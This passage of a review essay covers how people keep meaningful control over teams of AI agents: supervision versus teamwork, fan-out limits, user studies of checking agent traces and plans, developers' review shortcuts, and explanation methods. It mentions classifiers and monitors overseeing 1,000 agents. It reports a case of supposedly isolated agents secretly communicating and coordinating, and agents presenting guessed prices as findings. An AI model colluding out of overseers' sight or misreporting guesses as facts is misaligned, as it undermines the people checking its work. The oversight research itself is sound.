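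Meaningful human control therefore has to be assessed for the whole system as well as for each agent. The agencies could give one person authority over the valley's airspace, or assign each fleet its own altitude. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly propose separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The approach is harder to apply to the stock market, where competing firms own the trading programs, but an exchange can still halt all trading after a sharp fall.

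In the second case, the operator has a stop button but no time to use it. Suppose the stop command works within two seconds, as the earlier requirement demands, but the drone releases its parcel one second after the warning appears. The system passes the engineers' test, but the operator cannot prevent the drop. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) discusses a NATO research group's definition of human control, which requires people to be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system.

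Someone may still control the drone, such as an engineer who set a safe limit the day before, understood the drone and accepted responsibility for it. Writers on weapons disagree about whether such earlier decisions are enough. Some insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others argue that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to do so. The relief agency should not count the operator's button as a safeguard against bad drops.

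In the third case, a person approves an action without understanding it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations without really taking part in the assessment. Neither person exercises meaningful control. The approval may even do harm, because the records will show a human decision where nobody used any judgement, and the approver becomes a convenient scapegoat. Asking for fewer approvals may help more than adding explanations, since a volunteer with twenty doubtful images to check has more time for each than one with two hundred. The next section covers experiments that test how well people check language-model agents.

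### Supervision or teamwork

Most of these arrangements treat the person as a supervisor. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe the standard version, in which the supervisor plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. They argue that supervisors who have little to do lose track of the situation and become less skilled, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. The US Army found that operators of its Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces, often lost track of what was in the air. Organisations may respond to such failures by automating more, which makes the problem worse.

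Tsamados and colleagues think supervision is even less suitable for systems built on foundation models, which are large, broadly trained models such as language models. These systems process information faster than people can follow, and they cannot reliably detect when they can't do a task. Their behaviour also varies so much that a supervisor may not know what an abnormal action looks like. They often depend on people for instructions and to check their output, so the person is already taking part in the work.

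Tsamados and colleagues therefore prefer to see control as something that people and agents produce together. Members of such a team need a shared understanding of the task, good communication, a way to commit to an action, and conventions that develop as they work together. Three conditions that engineers often set for teamwork cover much of the same ground:

- **Observability** means that team members can see what the others are doing and what state they are in. A drone reports that its battery is low before it turns back.
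- **Predictability** means that they can anticipate what the others will do. The operator knows that a drone with a low battery always flies to the nearest base.
- **Directability** means that they can change what the others do. The operator can send the drone to a different base because the nearest one is flooding.

People need to be able to observe, predict and redirect a system to stay in control of it. For example, an operator who can observe a drone and predict that it will fly into floodwater still can't prevent its loss without being able to redirect it.

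One of Verhagen's experiments gives some support for having people and robots work as a team. Participants in a simulated search-and-rescue task received advice from a robot that was right every time at first, then half the time, and later two-thirds of the time. Their trust followed the robot's accuracy more closely when they acted jointly with it than when they worked separately. The correlations were 0.60 and 0.69 for joint work, and 0.40 and 0.42 for separate work. However, participants who acted jointly with the robot were no better at relying on it only when they should.

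Teamwork can also hide who decides. Suppose a human planner and a software orchestrator work out a delivery schedule over forty messages. The planner wants to supply the hospital first, the orchestrator reports a fuel shortage, and they settle on a route that leaves one village until the next day. The planner may feel that the software made the choice, even though the log records the planner's agreement. Shared control, in which a person and a machine both steer at once, raises the same difficulty. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend it for situations that change quickly, but it may be hard to reconcile with their demand for clear links between actions and human decisions.

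Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on human-machine teams has focused more on performance than on control. They also cite a review of 76 experiments, most of them done in laboratories. Their case for teamwork is therefore stronger as a criticism of supervision than as evidence that teams keep people in control.

The two views can be combined, because supervisors also need agents they can observe, predict and direct. For example, a relief team could discuss routes freely but require a named person to approve any plan that leaves a village without food. It would get the benefits of teamwork for most decisions and keep a clear record of who made the most serious ones.

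### Attempts to measure control

Van der Waa and colleagues proposed three measures of meaningful human control: whether people feel in control, whether the team follows ethical guidelines, and whether it acts according to the people's own moral values. They mainly explored the first in a study with seven health professionals, who worked with a software agent in a simulated pandemic. The participants had to send each patient to intensive care, a general ward or home, and there were too few beds. They did one round alone, then tried three ways of working with the agent, with 16 patients in each round.

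| Arrangement | Who decided | What the participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person, after seeing the agent's recommendation | A strong sense of control |
| Task allocation | The agent left morally difficult cases to the person and decided the rest; the person could change this division | Some control, but difficulty keeping an overview |
| Supervised autonomy | The agent, using values the person had given in a questionnaire | No sense of control, and the least responsibility for patients |

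In the last two arrangements, the agent gave patients three points for severe symptoms, two for average and one for mild. It then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for characteristics such as age or having children, depending on the participant's answers to a questionnaire. A patient with 2.5 points or more qualified for intensive care. Two characteristics that the participant prioritised could therefore move a patient with average symptoms from the ward to intensive care. The participants had shaped these decisions, but they did not feel that filling in the questionnaire gave them control.

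Under task allocation, some participants felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. If the agent gave a patient the last intensive care bed, the participant could no longer offer it to anyone else. The participant and the agent each decided about their own patients, but the agent's decisions reduced the participant's options, much as one fleet of drones can block another. Overall, participants felt responsible only for their own decisions.

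Participants liked the advice arrangement best, but it shows why a feeling of control is a poor measure on its own. They made every final decision and felt in control, yet many changed their minds when the agent disagreed with them because they thought its advice represented the opinion of doctors in general. The researchers had actually derived the advice from the answers of ten non-experts, who had assigned care without any limit on beds.

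The study was exploratory, and one participant missed the task-allocation round because of a technical fault. Everyone tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The average rating for feeling responsible fell from 4.58 out of 5 with advice to 4.16 with task allocation, but a difference that small means little in such a small group.

Verhagen, at Delft University of Technology, looked for more objective measures. He asked five researchers who had published on meaningful human control to discuss a firefighting robot that makes routine decisions itself and leaves morally sensitive ones to its operator. One method they considered, taken from work on automated driving, uses a six-point scale to score four things: how much operational control a person exercises, how involved they are, how well they understand the system, and how well they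 understand their moral responsibility. Low scores on the earlier items affect the later ones. The experts found the method useful for comparing designs, but rejected the idea of a minimum score for sufficient control.

They also discussed how often an operator catches the robot's mistakes. When the robot wrongly treats a morally sensitive situation as routine, the operator scores a hit by taking over and a miss by failing to. The hit rate is

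hits ÷ (hits + misses)

If the robot makes ten such mistakes and the operator takes over in seven cases, the hit rate is 70%. The experts considered the hit rate more important than how often the operator takes over unnecessarily. That may be reasonable with one robot, but an operator who took over every decision would score 100% and would again be approving each action. With many robots, every unnecessary intervention also takes attention away from another robot that may need it.

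The experts warned that outcomes alone do not show whether people were in control, since a good outcome may be luck and a person in control can still make a mistake. Verhagen therefore recommends running several simulations and interviewing operators about what they missed. If an operator missed a problem because the robot sent too many messages, the robot needs to be improved, whereas an operator who did not recognise the moral issue may need training.

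When Verhagen applied this approach in a later experiment, people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. That is encouraging for the forward link between people's decisions and their sense of responsibility. But both his work and the triage study paired one person with one agent, so neither could have detected a problem like the two fleets blocking the mountain pass.

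## How well people can check and steer teams of agents

Oversight means watching, checking and correcting agents. This takes time, attention and skill, and one person has a limited amount of each. For example, an operator who can see and stop every drone in a fleet still has to notice which one needs to be stopped.

### How many agents one person can serve

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers developed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can run at once, a number they called fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from neglect time, how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on the robot, including time spent thinking.

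fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

If a drone flies alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten drones. If each of David's 1,000 drones needs a six-second decision every ten minutes, he can handle 100 of them, and the agency needs nine more people to handle the rest.

By the same calculation, making language-model agents faster can reduce the number one person can supervise. Suppose a coding agent works for 30 minutes and a developer needs ten minutes to review the result. The developer can keep four agents busy. If a new model does the same work in ten minutes, the developer can keep only two busy and still gets through only six reviews an hour. Once reviewing fills the developer's day, faster agents don't increase output unless the reviews become quicker or fewer.

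Fan-out usually overestimates how many robots one person can manage in a large team. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer as the team grows. They had also overestimated neglect time by measuring how long robots could run unattended. Real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave robots shorter tasks than necessary because they did not trust them. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated searches levelled off at about eight, but that some tasks have no such plateau.

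An average workload also doesn't show how long robots wait for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements from a single robot to estimate the load on an operator who helps ten. In the most demanding of four tasks, which involved a test tube, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten robots would occupy the operator 31% of the time. The paper warns that this figure puts no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If the robots got into trouble independently, two or more would need help at the same moment about 4% of the time. But drones flying in the same valley may all need help at once when a storm hits. Spare capacity therefore matters, and Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum.

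The estimate also does not account for whether a check finds anything. The volunteer with two hundred images could nearly double their fan-out by looking at each image for half as long. In Olsen and Wood's simulations, a simple robot stopped when it hit an obstacle, so the operator could tell that it needed help. A language-model agent that cannot find a fact may guess and carry on, so somebody has to spot the guess.

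### Finding errors in an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people oversee agents. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience of agents. The researchers used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and runs code for its user. It shows the user a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, actions and stated reasons, along with screenshots.

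In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The counts below exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Wrong results | An error that participants missed |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the basket held only two of them |
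| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent could not find the youth price and estimated it |

The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium charges residents different prices. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

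Some results were hard to call right or wrong. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. One person got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. A better agent would not remove the need for these judgements, because people often decide what they want only when they see a result.

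Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text explained the answer and linked to the evidence. A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, such as that a family buying museum membership did not want to bring guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. Each design was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

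People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show that the agent opened the right staff directory without showing that it read the wrong line.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the original one. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original interface and 37 of 48 with the new one.

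That small gain of two correct judgements came from rejecting fewer good answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface. With the new interface, they took 230 seconds on average when they caught an error, down from 271. They were also more confident in their judgement when they missed one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

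Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the interface's green ticks contributed to this confidence. They had prepared the annotations by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed in its trace that it was, so the ticks repeated the agent's errors while appearing to be a check on its work.

### What a study of twelve people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as an effect size called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results, with a correction for small samples. Participants found errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. That gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The values are negative because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

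| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken over all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence over all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement, so the study cannot show that the interface makes no difference. The interval for catching errors faster includes zero, so even this result might be due to chance. Only the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The calculation treated the answers as independent, although each participant gave several, so the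 true uncertainty is probably greater.

A study of 12 people can show that a mistake happens and let people explain why they make it, but it is too small to measure how often the mistake happens. Ten wrong results in 12 attempts are consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 55% and 95%. The confidence effect should be tested in a larger study first, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong judgement has little reason to look again.

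The agent in the last two studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that doesn't mean people would catch more of the ones that remain. A reviewer who has seen fifty correct answers in a row may well check the next one less carefully.

### Editing a team's plan

People can also correct a team's plan before the agents carry it out. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an orchestrator that divides a question among four agents, which handle code, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning. The screen shows the plan as a diagram in which each box is a subtask for one agent and each arrow shows a result going to an agent that needs it.

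Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory each repaired eight plans that could contain errors. For four plans, they had basic tools, which let them change the boxes by hand or write comments and have the model redo the whole plan. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part of the plan, or merge and split boxes with the model's help. The extra tools made the work less tiring and reduced the number of exchanges with the model, but the plans came out slightly better with the basic tools.

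One explanation is that easier editing leaves people with more to check. Participants compared having the model redo the whole plan to rolling dice, because it might spoil parts that had been right. Early on, they inspected the intermediate results, but as they tired they accepted answers that merely looked plausible, while their trust in the model-assisted tools grew. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, much shorter than a working day.

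He and colleagues then tested how well the model itself revises plans. They damaged 200 good plans in various ways to create 1,150 cases, each with an instruction for undoing the damage. For the arithmetic problems, they also ran the repaired plans to see whether the final answer was right.

| What the model did | Average | Reworded a subtask | Added a missing subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84% | 86% | 86% |
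| Rewrote a selected part, seeing only that part | 55% | 90% | 13% |
| Rewrote a selected part, seeing the whole plan | 66% | 88% | 38% |

Changing one part of the plan leaves the rest alone, which is what users wanted. This works well for a change of wording but badly for a new subtask, because other agents have to receive and use its result. In the relief operation, adding a water-level check would not save the parcel if the agent that picks the landing site never got the reading.

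These figures probably overstate how well whole-plan revision works. The instructions for it named the exact box to change, while a tired user may only know that the answer looks wrong. The planner also ran on GPT-4o, so current models may handle local changes better. He and colleagues recommend that such systems preview the effect of each edit and warn about unconnected steps, such as a subtask whose result is never used. A program can find these, leaving people free to judge whether the plan makes sense.

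### How developers oversee agents at work

Unlike participants in an experiment, people at work decide for themselves what to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of files it must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. They could watch the agent as it worked, and they reviewed the result afterwards.

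Most of the developers never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, probably because small tasks finished quickly. They relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Trying to steer an agent partway through a task often didn't help. One developer said that an agent that had gone off course would not recover, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

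Review took much of the effort. Developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else at the same time. They coped by taking shortcuts:

- **Judging the plan instead of the work.** This fails when the agent departs from the plan, or when the plan is sensible but the agent carries out one step badly.
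- **Relying on tests.** Passing tests are good evidence if the tests cover what matters. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding may be in both.
- **Skimming.** A quick look at the summary or the list of changed files can reveal a missing part, but it is unlikely to reveal a wrong number.
- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.** One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted that they were no judge of the language.

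Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. That is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but agents with similar training may make the same ones, as with the trading programs.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Some developers matched their effort to the stakes. One let agents work without restriction on a throwaway demonstration, while another approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Trusting agents with unfamiliar work is harder to defend, because people then do the least checking on the work they understand least. It is also hard to reconcile with meaningful human control, which requires someone to understand what the system can do.

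Interviews can't measure how many errors people let through, because they only capture what people remember and are willing to admit. These developers were also experienced, worked mainly for well-funded companies and gave their agents small jobs. Agents can now work for much longer without help, which makes it harder to rely on a review at the end instead of monitoring them as they work.

### Directing dozens or hundreds of agents

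Companies that build agents have started to describe how their own staff direct agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) calls human attention a scarce resource and recommends ways to save it. Agents ask their questions all at once and repeat the background, so that the person does not have to remember it. A second agent checks the first one's work before a person sees it. Staff let an agent work more independently on a type of task after it has repeatedly done such tasks well. Some teams also limit how much agents may do in a day, so that people can keep up with the reviews.

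In terms of fan-out, collecting the questions reduces the time people lose switching between agents, and the checking agent reduces the number of problems that reach them. The daily limit is the most direct of these measures because it keeps the agents' output within what the reviewers can handle.

One of Anthropic's engineering leaders applied these ideas to a large backlog of software tasks. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that needed human judgement. They then taught the agents to bring such decisions to them. This approach saves much work, but it depends on agents recognising hard decisions. An agent that treats a guessed price as a fact will not ask anyone about it. The article gives no error rates and promotes the company's product, so it is better evidence of what teams do than of how well the approach works.

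Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The work produced 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One researcher directed dozens of agents, according to Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on and showed which statements were ready to prove.

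In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. One agent led, with the other 999 as helpers. Giving each agent even one minute of attention an hour would have kept about 17 people busy. The researchers instead put their effort into preparation, supplying 60 statements to prove, the definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 results from the earlier proof.

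Software did the checking during the run. Lean and an automatic grader tested the proofs. Each agent worked in a closed environment with no internet access. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. People can oversee 1,000 agents this way, but they need to know how often the classifier and monitor miss something.

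Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. If the 60 statements match what the researchers meant, a program can confirm that the proof is valid without anyone reading its millions of lines. A relief agency has no program that can prove a field is a good place to drop food. Software could check distances, battery levels and the age of photographs, but people would still have to decide whether to supply the hospital or the village first. So the number of agents one person can direct depends heavily on how much of the checking a program can do reliably.

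Checking each agent separately can miss problems in the team as a whole. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to unwanted results for the group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a serious case in which large numbers of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating and acting together, which a reviewer who looked at one agent at a time could have missed.

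Supervisors therefore also need to monitor what agents exchange and what they produce together. For the drones in the mountain pass, a useful alarm would go off when several were stationary at the same time.

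## What it means to understand a decision made by many agents

An alarm for drones stuck in a mountain pass would let a supervisor know that something was wrong, but not why. To find out, the supervisor has to understand an outcome that no single drone chose. Researchers describe systems that help with this as transparent, interpretable or explainable, and often use the three words interchangeably.

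### Three definitions

*Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, Collins et al., 2026) distinguishes the three concepts by how an observer relates to some information and an object. The object can be an agent, an event or a procedure, such as the way a fleet chooses routes.

- Transparency is the degree to which the observer can observe relevant information about the object.
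- Interpretability is the extent to which the observer's information reduces their uncertainty about the object or improves their predictions of it.
- Explainability is the availability of reasons. An explanation is something one party communicates to another with the intention of making the object understandable. It is useful if it is true and improves the listener's predictions.

The same fleet can therefore be interpretable to its engineer but not to a villager. We can also use these definitions to test whether a log makes the fleet more interpretable. Suppose an operator correctly guesses the next landing site in five flights out of ten. If she gets eight right after reading the fleet's log, the log has made the fleet more interpretable to her, but if she still gets five right, it has only made the fleet more transparent.

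A system can be transparent, interpretable or explainable without having the other two properties. An agency could publish every sensor reading from its drones and every number in the neural network that steers them. The fleet would be transparent, but hardly anyone could use those numbers to predict its flights or find the reasons for them. A farmer who has watched another agency's drones for a month may know that they turn back when the wind rises. Their behaviour is interpretable to her, although the agency keeps its software secret and answers no questions. A third agency might run a helpline that tells residents, truthfully, that the planning software put their village last because of its low priority score. The decision has an explanation, but the residents can't see the scores or predict what will happen tomorrow.

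Verhagen draws a similar line between transparency, which he defines as disclosing information, and explainability, which means clarifying it.

### Four dimensions

Woodgate and colleagues add four dimensions that affect what an observer needs to know. The parcel that landed in floodwater illustrates all of them.

The epistemic dimension is the observer's standpoint. An operator inside the system can see the drone's route, while a resident outside it sees only a box in the water. Observers may also look at different levels. An auditor may want to know why the whole operation loses so many parcels, while a planner may want to know why one volunteer's label misled the team.

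The functional dimension covers the system's properties and how decisions are made within it. Engineers can read a drone's rule about battery levels directly, but they need other methods to study vision software that learned from examples. To understand the volunteer's decision, they would have to ask what the volunteer knew and cared about.

The temporal dimension covers whether the observer is interested in the past, present or future, and whether they have to update their understanding as the system changes. An inquiry can spend weeks on a lost parcel, but an operator with ten seconds to redirect a drone needs a short explanation. Most existing methods explain a single output, as *Transparency in Agentic AI* points out, whereas the risks of language-model agents depend on a whole sequence of steps.

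The social dimension covers who observes whom and whether they meet once or repeatedly. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish two kinds of group. The volunteers who label images form an aggregate group, because they work alone and share only a category. Their history, such as the pictures they saw and how long they had been working, can explain their errors. A planning committee acts jointly, so its intentions help explain what it does.

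Observers also want different things from an explanation. End users want to know whether to rely on a decision, and people affected by it want to know whether they were treated fairly. Regulators want to know whether the system is safe, and builders want to know how to fix it. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), even early builders of systems with several language-model agents had different ideas of transparency. Some wanted to see the agents' exchanges laid out like a group chat, and others wanted measurements that would help them check the output. One said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong.

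### When every agent has a good reason

Suppose two shelters each need 90 food packs for the night. Shelter A has 40 and shelter B has 50. Ten drones can each deliver ten packs before dark, which is enough for both. Each drone follows the sensible rule of flying to the shelter with the lower stock in the latest report. They all read the same report, so they all fly to A. Shelter A ends up with 140 packs, while B still has only 50, so 40 people there go without.

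An investigator could check each of the ten drones' reasons and find the same true one every time, that A had less food. This explains why each drone went to A, but not why B received nothing. To explain B's outcome, the investigator needs to know that all the drones used the same report and that none of them took account of where the others were going. These facts about the group don't appear in any drone's reasons.

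Changing one drone's decision does not reveal the problem either. If one drone had flown to B, the shelter would have had 60 packs and still been short. Four drones would have had to go there instead. The fault is in how the drones coordinate, and the agency could correct it by having each drone announce its destination before the next one chooses.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

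People often ask why an agent did one thing instead of another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a way to answer such questions for agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent has a tree of goals, with the possible ways to reach each goal branching off below it. To explain an action, the software collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible and the preferences that ruled out other branches.

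In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann, whose office has a better machine, was out;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the software gives a contrastive explanation, which leaves out everything that applies equally to both choices. Only two parts remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations kept growing with the complexity of the decision, but the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full version had more than about ten parts.

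Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

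Contrastive explanations produced about half a point more trust than full ones on a five-point scale. Trust in the group without explanations fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that people dislike long or complicated explanations.

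His study measured people's trust and how well they thought they understood the robot, so it can't show whether they could predict its behaviour better. A contrastive explanation can also fail to answer a person's question if it compares the decision with the wrong alternative. One explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Most participants preferred the full explanation in that case. Letting people name the alternative themselves would avoid this problem.

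For decisions that affect a whole group, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, apply the idea to software that plans for everyone at once. In their example, several people share a storage depot, and Alice asks why there is no room for her bed. The method has four steps:

1. The software takes the original plan, which leaves the bed out.
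2. It adds a rule that the bed must be included.
3. It solves the problem again, looking for a good plan that changes little else.
4. It lists the differences between the two plans.

Step 3 maximises

*α* × (quality of the new plan) − *β* × (number of changes from the old plan)

A large *α* prioritises the best possible alternative, and a large *β* prioritises a short explanation. In Alice's case, the new plan removes Bob's bed to make room for hers. Bob values his at 4 and Alice values hers at 2, so the group would lose 2 units of value. Alice can be told just the total loss, or exactly what Bob would give up.

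Zehtabi and colleagues tried this on 207 computer science students. Each student received a deliberately bad result in two or three invented situations and rated how much they wanted to complain from 1 to 5, before and after an explanation. For comparison, some students got an apology instead of an explanation: "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated."

| Situation | Before | After the apology | After the total loss | After the full list of changes |
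|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing items in a shared depot | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Dividing up tasks | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Seating wedding guests | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Planning vehicle routes | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

Both kinds of explanation reduced the wish to complain significantly more than the apology did. This benefits the organisation that runs the software, but not necessarily Alice. The original plans were the best available under the software's own measure of value, so the students had no faulty plan to detect. The same explanation would do harm if it calmed people after an unfair decision. Alice learns from the explanation that Bob's bed counts for 4, but not whether Bob exaggerated, and Bob may not want her to know how he values his belongings.

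A counterfactual question is about what the result would have been if an agent had acted differently. *MACIE* (2025) describes a method for answering such questions about groups of agents. The software replaces one agent's actions with a baseline sequence, uses a learned model to simulate how the other agents and their surroundings respond, and compares the outcome with the real one. It repeats this with different baselines and averages the results. The other agents' responses matter because a second drone might cover for the first. But for faults like the one in the shelter case, investigators also need to test several changes together, or a change to the shared rule.

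*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) gives this kind of simulator to a language model. To explain why a car changed lanes, the model can remove another vehicle or change its actions, then run the scene again. In one case, the car stayed in its lane and kept going smoothly when a second car did not merge in front of it. The simulator made explanations more correct for every model tested. However, one model's explanation was that the car had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid the other vehicle. The simulation showed that the merging car mattered, but it did not rule out other reasons.

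### Explanations that cite norms

Sometimes the best reason for an action is a rule. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that shops for someone who wants glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one. The robot has a rule to bring everything the person wants and a more important rule against stealing, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

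The rules are logical formulas with priorities, and the robot chooses the course of action that violates them least. When someone asks why the robot did something, the software first checks that the robot did it. It then looks for another possible course of action, works out which rules that one would have broken, and compares the two. If the person asks why the robot did not bring both the glasses and the watch, it replies that it could have, but that this would have broken a more important rule. If the person then asks how, it replies that it would have had to leave with the glasses without paying for them. If the person asks why it bought the glasses, it replies that the watch would have been just as good.

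Kasenberg and colleagues had 89 people read five of these conversations in one of three versions. One version cited the rules in ordinary English, another mentioned "more important rules" without naming them, and the third quoted the formulas almost word for word. People who read the ordinary English version felt they understood the robot's decisions best. The version people read accounted for about 28% of the variation in these ratings, but only 12% of the variation in trust. The study involved only one robot and again measured how well people thought they understood it.

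Agents can also use norms to justify their actions to each other, and these explanations can change the norms a group follows. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) gives the example of Alice's phone ringing in a meeting. Bob's agent would penalise Alice because phones should be silent in meetings. Her agent explains that the call was urgent and came from a family member, and that it follows norms to let such calls through. Bob's agent weighs those norms and either accepts the explanation or penalises her anyway. If it penalises her, her agent changes the weight it gives each norm.

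### Summaries of joint plans and learned behaviour

A person who has to approve the routes of many robots may mainly want to know whether the robots will collide. This is hard to check in a single drawing of all the routes, because lines often cross at places that the robots pass at different times. *MAPS-X* (2020) divides the plan into periods. The software follows the robots forward in time until two routes cross, ends the first period just before that point and starts another. The person then looks at a series of pictures, one for each period, in which no lines cross.

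Dividing a finished plan this way is easy for a computer, but the plan may need too many pictures to be useful. Finding a plan that needs only a few is much harder. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2022) notes that this problem is NP-complete even for two agents, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Designers may therefore have to accept longer routes to get a plan that people can check.

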